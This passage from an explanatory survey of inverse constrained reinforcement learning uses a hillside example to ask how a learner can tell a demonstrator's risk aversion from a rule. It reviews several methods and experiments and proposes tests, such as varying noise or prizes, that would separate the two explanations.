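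The method compares returns by first-order stochastic dominance, under which one route dominates another if it is no more likely to fall short of any threshold. With the hillside's payoffs, neither route dominates at p = 0.1, because the strip is more likely to fall short of 0 and the detour is more likely to fall short of 8. To measure how far the demonstrator's route is from dominating its own, the learner takes the thresholds that her route is more likely to fall short of and adds up the differences in probability. These thresholds lie between 6 and 10, where the detour always falls short and the strip does so one time in ten, so the total is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

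The learner then alternates between changing the reward distributions to reduce this total and retraining its own policy to get the best CVaR under the new rewards.

The attitude to risk chosen for the policy largely determines whether the learner has to change the rewards. At p = 0.1, a policy that optimizes for its worst 5 percent of outcomes already takes the detour, as the demonstrator does, so the rewards can stay as they are. A risk-neutral policy takes the strip, so the learner has to lower the strip's reward to match the demonstrator.

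Wu and colleagues placed two goals in a small grid, one with a reliable reward and one whose reward varied widely around 1. A simulated risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From those runs, the learner inferred that both goals were valuable and that one was uncertain. Bayesian IRL, which also represents uncertainty about rewards but matches only average returns, did not detect the variance.

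They also tested it on simulated robots with a hazard similar to our ledge. A running robot that went too fast had a 10 percent chance of a large penalty at each step. From ten demonstrations by a cautious expert, the learner scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for behaviour cloning. ValueDICE, an imitation method that assumes risk neutrality, scored 1,259.

A third test used recordings of mice moving freely, with no reward on offer. The learner inferred rewards from behaviour alone, and the average inferred rewards correlated modestly (about 0.3) with the animals' dopamine levels.

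The results depend on choosing a reasonable risk measure. Wu and colleagues report that the exact choice makes little difference as long as it is not too far from the expert's own attitude. To estimate the effect of a bad choice, we can assume that rewards follow a bell curve with a known mean. The worst 5 percent of rewards average about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst half about 0.80. If the demonstrator judges by the worst half but the learner assumes she judges by the worst 5 percent, the learner can explain her avoidance with a spread about 2.6 times too small. Wu and colleagues list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work.

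A ban would affect the inferred rewards. If the uncertain goal in the grid had been off limits, the agent would always have gone to the other goal, and the learner would probably have inferred a poor or highly variable reward for the uncertain goal, which nobody had visited.

### How much caution a ban can imitate

We can work out how much caution a method that fits an attitude to risk must attribute to the demonstrator to explain a ban. Suppose the strip is off limits, but the learner does not consider rules and sees the demonstrator take the detour at lower and lower slip probabilities. The table gives the least caution that makes the detour's 6 at least as good as the strip.

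| Slip probability | Fraction of worst cases she judges by | Weight of a loss relative to a gain | Exponential coefficient a | Utility of 6 (fall = 0, prize = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.4 | 0.021 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 7.5% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.75% | 154 | 0.25 | 0.999 |
| 0 | no value works | no value works | no value works | 1 |

At p = 0.1 every figure would be ordinary for a person, so a learner would have no reason to suspect a rule, but at p = 0.001 most of the figures look bizarre. The exponential coefficient rises much more slowly than the weight on losses, so a learner that uses exponential utility could accept the extreme value without any obvious sign that it is wrong.

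That mistake affects predictions beyond the strip, because these methods treat caution as a trait of the person. A learner that infers a = 0.25 would predict that the demonstrator refuses a coin toss that could lose her 3, whatever she could win, and would expect the same caution on every road and staircase. A learner that inferred a ban on the strip would not change its predictions about other situations. The method of Wu and colleagues also confines the error to the strip, because it keeps the attitude fixed and changes only the strip's rewards.

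## Fitting a constraint and a risk attitude together

A learner that can infer only rules will mistake a demonstrator's caution for a prohibition. The opposite error, mistaking a prohibition for extreme caution, occurs when the learner can infer only caution. Methods that let the learner consider both mostly assume that the demonstrator is subject to a rule and takes care not to break it by accident. None of them estimates both the rule and the amount of care from the demonstrations. They fix the amount of care in advance or adjust it to suit the learner, and that choice affects the size of the forbidden area the learner infers.

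### Margins around a forbidden area

Suppose the quickest route across a grid passes through a cell next to a forbidden one. The demonstrator can use that cell safely if her moves always go as intended. But if the environment sometimes replaces her move with a random one, she may land in the forbidden cell, so she takes a route one cell further away. In a model without noise, only a ban on the adjacent cell would explain this detour, so a learner using that model marks both cells as forbidden.

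We can adapt the hillside to show how much depends on her carefulness. Divide the strip into rows, with row 1 at the ledge, and let the rows nearer the ledge be quicker. On each trip, a gust blows the walker one row towards the ledge with probability 0.08 and two rows with probability 0.02. She always sets out along row 4. The learner knows all this but does not know which rows are forbidden. At least three explanations fit:

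- Rows 1 to 3 are forbidden, and she accepts a 10 percent chance of a gust blowing her onto them.
- Rows 1 and 2 are forbidden, and she accepts a 2 percent chance but not a 10 percent one.
- Only row 1 is forbidden, and she does not accept even a 2 percent chance.

The more of the gap the learner attributes to the demonstrator's caution, the smaller the forbidden area it infers. Overestimating her caution is the more dangerous mistake because the learner may then enter a forbidden row when the wind drops. Underestimating it only makes the learner's route longer than necessary.

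The gusts also provide some evidence. In 100 trips she should land in row 3 about eight times and in row 2 about twice. If the learner can be sure that no recorded trip broke the rule, both rows must be permitted. This may partly explain why a little slipping made the learned constraint more accurate in Gaurav and colleagues' grid. But a walker who accepts a small risk of breaking the rule will sometimes break it, so her records would contain the same visits.

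### A risk measure on the cost

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build this kind of care into the learner. They argue that human experts are often risk-averse, so an agent that is indifferent to risk cannot reproduce their behaviour accurately. Their method, UAICRL, keeps rewards and costs apart. In driving, for example, the reward might be for arriving quickly and the cost for breaking traffic rules. The agent maximises its average reward, plus the causal entropy of its actions, subject to

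ρ(total cost) ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and ρ is a risk measure, in practice the CVaR over the worst fraction α of runs. When α is 1, ρ is the average, and this is an ordinary expected-cost constraint.

On the hillside, we can count each fall as a cost of 1. At p = 0.1, the average cost of using the strip is 0.1. The worst quarter of trips includes all the falls, so the CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. A budget of 0.2 would therefore permit the strip if the agent applies it to the average cost, but prohibit the strip if the agent applies it to the CVaR.

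Xu and Liu apply the risk measure only to the cost because an agent that is cautious about everything may earn very little reward. Their model therefore cannot represent our original cautious walker, who is under no rule. She would step onto the strip for a large enough prize, but a CVaR limit on falls stays the same whatever the prize, as do the thresholds of McPherson and colleagues.

UAICRL alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint. To calculate a CVaR, it needs the whole distribution of future cost and not just the average, so it uses the relation

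Z(s) = C(s, a) + γ × Z(s′).

Z(s) is the random total cost from state s onwards, C is the cost of the next step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The two sides of the equation have the same distribution. A neural network represents the distribution of Z(s) by 64 quantiles, which are levels that the total cost stays below with given probabilities. For the strip at p = 0.1, a well-trained network would put about 58 of them at 0 and six at 1. The average of the highest 16 is then close to the CVaR of 0.4.

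The policy update compares what each action gains with what it risks. For every action the agent tried, UAICRL calculates the reward advantage, which is how much more reward the action brought than expected, and a cost advantage, which measures how much it raised the CVaR of the cost. It then makes actions more likely when

reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

is high. The multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. UAICRL adjusts it according to how far the average cost is from the budget, so the CVaR affects which actions look expensive but does not set the price.

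The constraint update, from Malik and colleagues, lowers the feasibility φ of steps that only the agent takes. The cost of a step is 1 − φ. If rows 1 and 2 are forbidden and the agent is as careful as the demonstrator, it already walks in row 4, so the update does not lower φ for row 3. A less careful agent would walk in row 3, and the update would then mark that row as forbidden too.

Xu and Liu also address the uncertainty that arises when the learner has few demonstrations and must guess about states nobody visited. They call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from chance in the environment. To reduce it, they generate extra trajectories with a network that treats them like water flowing through pipes. The flow into each state must equal the flow out, and the demonstrations determine where the flow ends. Choosing actions in proportion to the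 flow produces new trajectories that resemble the demonstrations.

UAICRL trains one flow network on the expert's trips and another on the agent's. It labels trips generated by the first as permitted and trips generated by the second as forbidden, without checking whether they obey the real rule. In a grid example, adding the generated trips removed some of the false bans that Malik and colleagues' method had inferred.

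### Grids, robots and traffic

Xu and Liu tested UAICRL on three seven-by-seven grids with different forbidden cells. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target without entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results when the environment replaced one action in a hundred with a random one. It lists the average reward, followed by the share of runs that broke the constraint.

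| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral ICRL | 0.244 / 0.53 | 0.532 / 0.33 | 0.033 / 0.63 |
| Simple classifier | 0.451 / 0.33 | 0.716 / 0.19 | 0.125 / 0.58 |
| UAICRL | 0.650 / 0.13 | 0.683 / 0.09 | 0.359 / 0.34 |

UAICRL had the fewest violations in every setting. The classifier, which learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's without a maximum entropy model, earned slightly more reward in setting 2 but violated the constraint twice as often.

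Accidents can explain only a small part of these large improvements. On a twelve-move route, which is long for this grid, the chance of at least one random action is about 11 percent, and most random actions would do no harm. Risk-neutral ICRL broke the constraint in 53 percent of runs in setting 1, so most of its violations must have come from a wrong constraint or a badly trained policy. Making random actions ten times rarer barely changed UAICRL's violation rate, which went from 0.13 to 0.09 in setting 1 and from 0.34 to 0.38 in setting 3. The extra trajectories may therefore account for much of the improvement, but the grid results do not separate their effect from that of the risk measure.

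The robot tests include two versions of UAICRL, each with one part removed. The tests used five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with random noise added to every movement. Both reduced versions generally did better than the older methods. The extra trajectories helped most on the more complex robots and made little difference on the swimmer and the pendulum, where Xu and Liu think the demonstrations already covered more of the possible states.

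More noise did not always make the results worse. Xu and Liu suggest that small amounts of noise are hard for the cost network to detect, whereas larger amounts produce a visible spread and lead to stricter constraint functions. This is good for safety but worrying for anyone who wants to recover the rule, because a rule about where a robot may go should not become stricter when the environment is noisier. If the learned constraint becomes stricter with noise, it probably includes some of the caution as well as the rule.

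In the German motorway task that Baert and colleagues also used, the constraint was a speed limit of 40 metres per second, and noise affected the agent's own actions. UAICRL earned the most reward and kept violations fairly low. A method that adds a learned penalty directly to the reward broke the limit less often, but its policy was too cautious to earn much reward.

Xu and Liu also gave agents the true constraints, to see how the risk measure affects behavior when there is nothing to infer. In a grid, a standard agent moved alongside the forbidden cells, while the risk-sensitive agent moved diagonally away from them and kept a wider gap. On the simulated robots, using CVaR at α = 0.25 usually led to fewer violations than using the average, but it sometimes made the agent so conservative that it collected rewards inefficiently.

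### Who chooses the risk level?

In UAICRL, the designer chooses α rather than learning it from the demonstrations. On the windy hillside, that choice determines which rows the learner considers forbidden. Suppose a trip has a cost of 1 if the walker enters a forbidden row, and the budget is 0.2. The CVaR is then the chance of entering divided by α, so the highest chance she accepts is 0.2 × α.

| Fraction of worst cases (α) | Highest chance accepted | Rows inferred to be forbidden |
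|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 20% | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 5% | 1 and 2 |
| 5% | 1% | 1 |

In all three cases the best permitted route is row 4, so the demonstrations cannot show that the designer chose the wrong value. The budget is no easier to determine. When there is only one kind of accident and it can happen only once per trip, a CVaR limit of 0.2 over the worst quarter of trips is the same as a limit of 0.05 on the average, so α and ε reduce to a single number. To distinguish them, the learner would need costs that vary from trip to trip, for example because some trips include several falls.

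Xu and Liu used a budget of 0.00000001, since no policy can rule out accidents in a noisy environment. With a budget this small, α hardly matters to the constraint itself. Judging by the worst quarter of outcomes instead of the average changes the permitted chance of an accident from one in 100 million to one in 400 million, and neither is realistic in their noisy tests. α presumably matters because it makes rare accidents count up to four times as much during the policy update. Raising λ could have a similar effect.

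They set α separately for each robot. The table compares those settings with the share of runs that broke the constraint.

| Robot | α | Risk-neutral ICRL | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

An α of 0.95 is almost risk-neutral, because it can raise the weight of the worst cases by only about 5 percent. The large reductions in violations occurred on the two robots with α = 0.25. The robots differ in many other ways, and each figure is an average over only four training runs, so this is weak evidence that the risk measure caused the difference. Still, "risk-sensitive" describes the experiments with α = 0.25 much better than those with α = 0.95. On the ant, three of the simpler methods broke the constraint less often than UAICRL, but they earned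 less than half as much reward.

The way the demonstrations were made is a more serious problem for the argument about risk-averse experts. The paper's official code (Jasonxu1225, *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) first trains an agent that knows the true constraints, at a chosen noise level, and then records that agent's runs. It trains the agent with PPO-Lagrange, which limits the average cost and is risk-neutral. The resulting expert may still leave some margin, because accidents raise its average cost, but it is not the risk-averse expert that the paper's method is meant to imitate.

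The experiments therefore show that UAICRL can learn a safer policy from a risk-neutral expert's runs, but not that it can separate a rule from risk aversion, because the expert had no risk aversion. If the agent's α is smaller than the demonstrator's, we would expect the agent to stay further from the forbidden area than she does. The constraint update would then have to shrink the forbidden area to bring the agent back to her route, as in the lower rows of the hillside table.

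These problems don't arise when an engineer already knows the rule and wants an agent that takes few risks with it. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) addresses that situation. It also combines a risk-neutral objective with a CVaR constraint, and tests this by limiting a simulated agent's speed. The risk level there expresses how careful the engineer wants the agent to be, whereas in inverse learning it is an assumption about the demonstrator that can be false.

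### Subtracting a known margin

Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, instead model how the demonstrator arrives at her margin. They assume that the noise has a known maximum size and that she makes sure she obeys the constraint even under the worst possible noise. She may also see only part of her situation, such as her position but not her speed, and see that part inaccurately.

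She begins with a nominal path, which she would follow if there were no noise. She also has a feedback law, which determines how she corrects her actions when she sees she is off the path. "Closed-loop" refers to these corrections. Her margin has to cover the largest deviation that could remain after she makes them.

For example, suppose gusts can push a walker up to 1 metre sideways at each step, and she corrects half of her deviation before the next gust. Her largest deviation d satisfies d = 0.5 × d + 1, so it is 2 metres. If she corrected the whole deviation, it would be 1 metre. Two walkers with the same nominal path may therefore have forbidden ground at different distances from it, and the learner must observe how each walker corrects her deviations to tell which distance applies.

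The learner recovers the constraint in three steps:

1. It compares demonstrations that share a nominal path and a feedback law. Subtracting one run from another cancels the nominal path, and what remains is how differences in what she saw changed what she did. A least-squares fit to these differences gives the feedback law.
2. With the feedback law known, it works out the nominal path.
3. It calculates the largest deviation that the noise could cause and looks for constraints under which the nominal path is optimal with that much margin. For this it uses the mathematical conditions that hold at a constrained optimum, as Zhang and colleagues do for dynamics without noise.

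Chiu and colleagues prove that when the dynamics are linear and the recording is free of errors, the learner recovers the feedback law and the nominal path exactly, provided the demonstrations are varied enough. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the length of a run, and is at least 43 for a run of 21 observations of two coordinates each. Errors in the results grow at most in proportion to errors in the recording.

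When several constraints still fit, the learner treats a plan as safe only if it is safe under all of them. As long as the assumptions hold, it therefore never approves a plan that breaks the true constraint.

Each simulated test used 100 demonstrations. The vehicles ranged from a simple moving point to a quadcopter, and the tests covered several kinds of feedback. The method located the obstacles accurately, while an earlier method designed for demonstrations without noise put them in the wrong place. This is probably the clearest evidence so far that a learner can remove a margin caused by noise and recover the rule behind it.

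The method depends on knowing how careful the demonstrator is. Chiu and colleagues implicitly set the strictest risk level by assuming that the demonstrator prepares for the worst possible noise. On the windy hillside, the learner would allow for a push of two rows and conclude that only row 1 is forbidden. If the walker actually accepts the 2 percent chance of such a push, row 2 is also forbidden, and the guarantee fails. Overestimating the size of the noise has the same effect. The learner must also know the demonstrator's objective and the general form of the constraint, such as box-shaped obstacles.

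The assumption about carefulness is easier to defend when the demonstrator is a machine. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) study robots with safety filters, programs that change an intended action when it would lead to danger. A robot watching another one can use the filter's structure to infer the constraint from the filtered actions. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which this succeeds, prove that the inference converges, and test it on four-legged robots.

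The guarantee that the robots stay safe around each other requires a sufficiently large "constraint activation distance", roughly the distance at which a constraint starts to influence a robot's actions. The observer can subtract this margin because it has the filter's specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for a human driver.

### Demonstrators who differ in caution

Most data sets come from people who differ in how cautious they are. In *DIAL*, Yoo and Seo (2025) try to learn one shared constraint from experts who have different attitudes to risk and perform different tasks. Using several tasks should reduce false bans, because drivers turning left may never visit a part of the junction that drivers turning right always use.

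DIAL learns a Beta distribution for the probability that each trajectory is safe, rather than a single feasibility score. It then takes the average of the lowest part of that distribution, which is a CVaR. For a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, the full average is 0.8, but the average of the lowest tenth is only about 0.45. If the learner were almost certain that the probability was 0.8, both averages would be close to 0.8.

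During training, DIAL picks the fraction at random for each update so that the constraint network learns to work at many risk levels. It also encourages the agent to visit as many states as it can within the learned limits. When the agent moves to a new task, the designers try several fractions and keep the one that works best. In one test, the agent trained on left and right turns at a junction and then had to reach a new destination through more aggressive traffic. Yoo and Seo report that DIAL was safer and succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with, across driving and robot control.

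This procedure is sensible for an engineer who wants a safe car, but it does not measure any demonstrator's caution. The fraction that works best on a new task describes how the learner should behave there, and it may be quite different from the risk level of the people who provided the data. Also, either disagreement between experts or a shortage of data can widen the Beta distribution.

Suppose half the demonstrators use the strip at p = 0.1 and the other half take the detour. The strip counts as unsafe with a low fraction and safe with a high one, but neither setting explains why the demonstrators chose differently. Yoo and Seo assume that every demonstration meets the original environment's safety requirements. If so, a single crossing shows that the strip is not forbidden, and something else, such as caution, must explain the detours.

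### Confidence about limited data

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the Beta distribution. The user sets a confidence level, such as 90 percent, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The paper describes choosing constraints to suit one's "risk profile", but this term refers to how much risk the user accepts of learning too loose a constraint, not to the demonstrator's attitude toward danger.

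Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues explain the idea with a lane change, where the learner must estimate the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. If nine people have judged it safe and none unsafe, that fraction is at least 0.79 with 90 percent confidence, assuming all fractions were equally likely beforehand. If all of 99 people judge it safe, the bound rises to 0.98. The method uses such lower bounds instead of the average, so more data permits a looser constraint at the same level of confidence. A neural network estimates how much each demonstration should count for or against a new trajectory.

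The method behaved as intended in tests with noisy simulated robots. With 150 demonstrations of a walking robot, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. At 80 percent confidence, violations eventually fell below 20 percent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher reward. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take the low violation rate as support for the confidence level, but the violation rate is the share of runs that break a constraint, while the confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough.

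The expert was again a PPO-Lagrange agent trained with the true constraints, and the data set included only its runs that broke no constraint. This filtering hides accidents. If a demonstrator uses the strip at p = 0.1 and an engineer deletes the trips that ended in a fall, the strip looks safe in the remaining data, which no longer show the risk the demonstrator accepted.

A high confidence level does not prevent the learner from mistaking caution for a rule. If the cautious walker is under no rule and the learner bans the strip, the learned constraint is certainly at least as strict as the true one, so the guarantee holds. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues suggest collecting more demonstrations when the learned policy earns too little reward. If a user requires an average of 7 at p = 0.1, the ban limits the learner to 6, so the user would have to collect more demonstrations. These will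 not loosen the ban, because the walker will keep taking detours.

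## Finding evidence that separates the explanations

Extra detours at p = 0.1 barely help separate the serious explanations, because all of them predict detours. With noisy choice at temperature 1, as in the causal model, each detour favours a ban over risk neutrality by about 3.7 to 1. But a demonstrator with exponential utility and a = 0.1 takes the detour 99.87 percent of the time without any ban, so each detour favours a ban over this degree of risk aversion by only 1.001 to 1.

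Ten detours are enough to dismiss risk neutrality, but it would take about 2,400 to favour the ban over this degree of caution by 20 to 1. Even then, the learner could suppose that she is slightly more cautious, with a at 0.2, and favouring the ban over that by 20 to 1 would take more than six million detours. To tell the explanations apart, the learner has to see her choose in settings where they predict different routes.

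### What one setting leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli work out how much a change of setting can reveal about an unknown utility function when the reward is known and nothing is prohibited. They show that on dry ground, where each action has a certain outcome, the utility function has no effect on which policies are best, because a utility that always rises with the return keeps certain returns in the same order. Dry ground is therefore the worst place to measure risk aversion, which also makes it the best place to look for a prohibition.

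When outcomes are random, demonstrations from one environment leave many utilities possible. On the earlier scale, a fall has a utility of 0 and the prize of 10 has a utility of 1. A detour at p = 0.1 shows only that the utility of 6 is at least 0.9. One walker may put it at 0.92 and another at 0.98, and both will take the detour. At p = 0.05, crossing the strip has an average utility of 0.95, so the first walker crosses and the second does not.

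Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen when either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. In each case they construct two utilities that explain the original demonstrations perfectly but share no optimal policy in the new setting. Even in the original setting, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility may fall well short under the other, so a learner that picks the wrong utility may imitate the demonstrator badly. These existence proofs show that the problem can arise but not how often it does.

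They also prove that a learner that saw all the optimal deterministic policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards could identify the utility function exactly. Nobody can collect that much data, but a few well-chosen settings can narrow the possibilities a lot. On the hillside, each new slip probability p tests whether the utility of 6 is above 1 − p. The learner can start with the range from 0.9 to 1, try p = 0.05, and then keep halving the part that remains. Five such tests shrink the range's width from 0.1 to about 0.003.

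A demonstrator under a ban takes the detour in all five tests. To explain this without a ban, the learner must infer that her utility for 6 is above 0.996, which means she gives up 3.9 on average to avoid a 1 in 320 chance of falling. The tests don't rule out risk aversion this strong, but they make it increasingly implausible.

### Lowering the noise

The same idea works without assuming a particular utility function. The table keeps the payoffs unchanged and shows how slippery the strip can be before each kind of demonstrator stops using it.

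| Demonstrator | Uses the strip when p is |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | below 0.133 |
| Under a chance constraint on the fall, threshold 0.05 | 0.05 or less |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | below 0.026 |
| Judges by the worst 10% of cases (CVaR) | below 0.013 |
| Under a ban on any risk of falling | 0 |
| Under a ban on the strip | never low enough |

The CVaR walker switches at the p that solves 10 − 300p = 6, and the exponential walker switches at the p that solves (1 − p) × e⁻¹ + p × e² = e⁻⁰·⁶.

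Real choices are noisier than this, so a single detour below a switching point does not rule out any explanation. The next table gives the factor by which one detour raises the odds of a ban relative to each alternative, again at temperature 1. The walker under the chance constraint is risk-neutral within her limit.

| Slip probability | Against risk neutrality | Against the 0.05 limit | Against exponential utility | Against worst-10% CVaR |
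|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 23 | 1.6 | 1.007 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 41 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

Three detours at p = 0.01 favour the ban over the exponential walker by more than 1,000 to 1. At p = 0.1, it would take about 5,500 detours to reach the same ratio. The three detours at p = 0.01 favour the ban over the CVaR walker by only about 50 to 1. A single trip along the strip would rule out the ban, provided the demonstrator never breaks her rules.

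The noise test also resolves the ambiguity in the previous section's windy hillside example, where the walker kept to row 4 and the learner could not tell how many of the rows nearer the ledge were forbidden. No number of trips in the wind could show this, but one trip in completely still air would, because the walker then needs no margin. She stays in row 4 if rows 1 to 3 are forbidden, moves to row 3 if only rows 1 and 2 are, and moves to row 2 if only row 1 is.

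However, different mechanisms can produce the same switching point. A walker who starts using the strip at p = 0.05 may be under a chance constraint with that threshold, or she may have an exponential utility with a = 0.064. Lowering the noise therefore cannot separate these two explanations.

The learner also needs an accurate estimate of p. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) study how errors in the learner's model of the environment affect the constraints it infers. Their learner recovers every cost function that fits the demonstrations. An action that the expert never took must count as a violation if it would have earned more than her own choice. Otherwise, it need not count as one.

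The error in the inferred costs has a proven upper bound with two parts. One part comes directly from mistakes in the transition probabilities, and the other from mistakes about how much better or worse each action is than the expert's. The second part can become large when an action the expert didn't take is only slightly better than the one she took.

On the hillside, this happens near p = 0.133, where the two routes are worth the same on average. If the true p is 0.15, the strip is worth 5.5, less than the detour, so the detour needs no explanation. A learner that estimates p at 0.1 values the strip at 7 and infers that it must be forbidden. To tell 0.1 from 0.133 with reasonable confidence, the learner would need to observe about 320 crossings. Some 30 of them would end in a fall, so tests on a real ledge would presumably use a dummy. Yue and colleagues designed two exploration strategies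 that concentrate sampling where it reduces these errors most, and one of them clearly beat other exploration methods in their experiments.

### Raising the prize

To separate a limit on risk from a dislike of it, we can leave the ground as it is and make the strip more attractive. Suppose p is 0.06, slightly over the limit of 0.05. In the worst 10 of every 100 trips there are then 6 falls and 4 safe crossings, so the CVaR walker values a strip with prize x at

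(6 × −20 + 4 × x) / 10 = −12 + 0.4x.

She accepts when x reaches 45, and the exponential walker accepts at about 22. A walker under the chance constraint or a ban refuses no matter how large the prize is.

The test can mislead us if we run it at p = 0.1, the setting that produced the original detours. The worst 10 percent of trips are then all falls, so the prize doesn't enter the CVaR walker's calculation. The exponential walker refuses because her utility levels off as returns grow, so even an infinite prize cannot make up for a 10 percent chance of −20. A detour despite a prize of a million therefore doesn't prove that there is a rule, since both of these walkers would also detour.

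| Demonstrator | Prize needed at p = 0.06 | Prize needed at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Utility √(20 + total) | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.1 | 22 | no prize is enough |
| Worst-10% CVaR | 45 | no prize is enough |
| Chance constraint, threshold 0.05 | no prize is enough | no prize is enough |
| Ban on the strip | no prize is enough | no prize is enough |

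At p = 0.1, we therefore learn very little if the demonstrator refuses a larger prize. If she accepts, as the walker with the square-root utility does at about 12, she is not under either rule. The test stops working for the exponential walker once p is above 0.074, and for the CVaR walker at 0.1.

Even inside the useful range, noise in her choices limits how strong the evidence from a refusal can be. At p = 0.06, the exponential walker values the strip at no more than a sure 8.1, however large the prize. Even for a very large prize, she would still take the detour about one time in ten, so one refusal can favour a rule over her kind of risk aversion by at most about 9 to 1.

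Huge prizes cause a different problem, because people break real rules when enough is at stake, as in Glazier and colleagues' example of speeding in an emergency. So a demonstrator who crosses for a million may still have been under a rule against crossing.

A better test is to find her switching point first, then raise the prize slightly on ground that is slightly more slippery than at that point. The exponential walker switches at p = 0.026, and at p = 0.03 a prize of 10.9 is enough to bring her back to the strip. The CVaR walker switches at p = 0.013, and at p = 0.015 she needs a prize of 10.6. A walker whose switching point comes from a chance constraint does not return, whether the prize rises by 1 or by 100.

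If the experimenter can't control the noise, softening the fall may help. At p = 0.1, the exponential walker will cross for the original prize of 10 once a net makes the fall no worse than −7.8. A rule against using the strip still keeps the demonstrator off it, and so does a limit on falls if landing in the net counts as a fall. The worst-10% walker is still hard to tell from a rule-follower, since at p = 0.1 she will not cross until the fall itself is worth 6.

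The prize test also helps where the test on dry ground is ambiguous. At p = 0, the demonstrator might take the detour because of a private drawback of the strip, such as the bad smell in the first section, rather than a ban. If the drawback is worth 5, she refuses a prize of 10 but accepts 12, whereas under a ban she refuses both.

### Demonstrations of other tasks

Engineers can rarely change an environment to suit an experiment, but they may already have demonstrations of several tasks in the same place. A driver who never uses a certain lane on the way to work may use it on the way to the airport, which would suggest that the lane is not prohibited. Different tasks attach different rewards to the same states, so comparing them is like running many tests that each change the reward for entering an avoided state.

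In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues used demonstrations of several tasks to correct a common fault of constraint learning, the tendency to forbid everything the expert didn't do. They trace the fault to demonstrations of a single task, which may cover too little of the state space. For example, training commonly rewards randomness, which makes the trained policy occasionally visit every reachable state. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert then forbids every state the expert never visited.

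Their method treats learning as a game between a set of policies, one for each task, and a single constraint that all of them must obey. Each round has two steps:

1. For every task, the learner trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. It then changes the constraint so that the behaviour of these policies costs as much as possible compared with the behaviour of the experts, adding up the difference over all the tasks.

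The constraint must permit all the experts' behaviour, so a state that looks prohibited in one task is not prohibited if an expert visits it in another.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. The learner received demonstrations of ten tasks with different starting points and goals. Within one round, it matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks. Over further rounds, it recovered the layout. When the learner rounded its estimates to "wall" or "no wall", its map agreed with the real maze on all 100 squares.

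A learner that saw only one of the tasks found all the real walls but also marked 15 of the 64 open squares as walls, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum did not work either. The learner has to fit all the tasks jointly, because averaging separate maps does not remove their false walls.

To identify the constraint completely, Kim and colleagues need enough tasks to produce as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 196 for a seven-by-seven grid with four moves. None of the policies may behave like a mixture of the others, and each expert must be giving up some reward because of the constraint. A walker heading away from the hillside gives up no reward, so her trips provide no evidence about the strip.

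They consider complete identification unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a learner that has seen enough of them will, on average, be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks. The number of tasks it needs grows with the square of the length of a run, but only with the logarithm of the number of constraints under consideration.

This corrects for gaps in the data but not for the expert's caution. Kim and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and that the dynamics are the same in every task, and they treat high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids as probably forbidden. If all ten tasks take place at p = 0.1, the exponential walker avoids the ledge in every one of them, however large the rewards beyond it, and the learner adds a wall beside the ledge with more confidence than before. The tasks would reveal her caution only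 if they also differed in how slippery the ground is. Records from different weather might provide that variation with little extra work, as long as someone noted the conditions.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

A learner that can request demonstrations can choose useful tasks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner picks the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the shortest path between them touches the part of the constraint where its estimate is most uncertain.

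The learner models the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point. It fits the model to the places where earlier demonstrations touched the constraint, then draws several plausible boundaries from it. On each boundary, it finds the point where the model is most uncertain and chooses a start and a goal so that the direct route would run into that point. If the demonstrator bends her path there, the bend shows where the boundary is. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm with seven joints. The method located the constraints more accurately than one that chose starts and goals at random.

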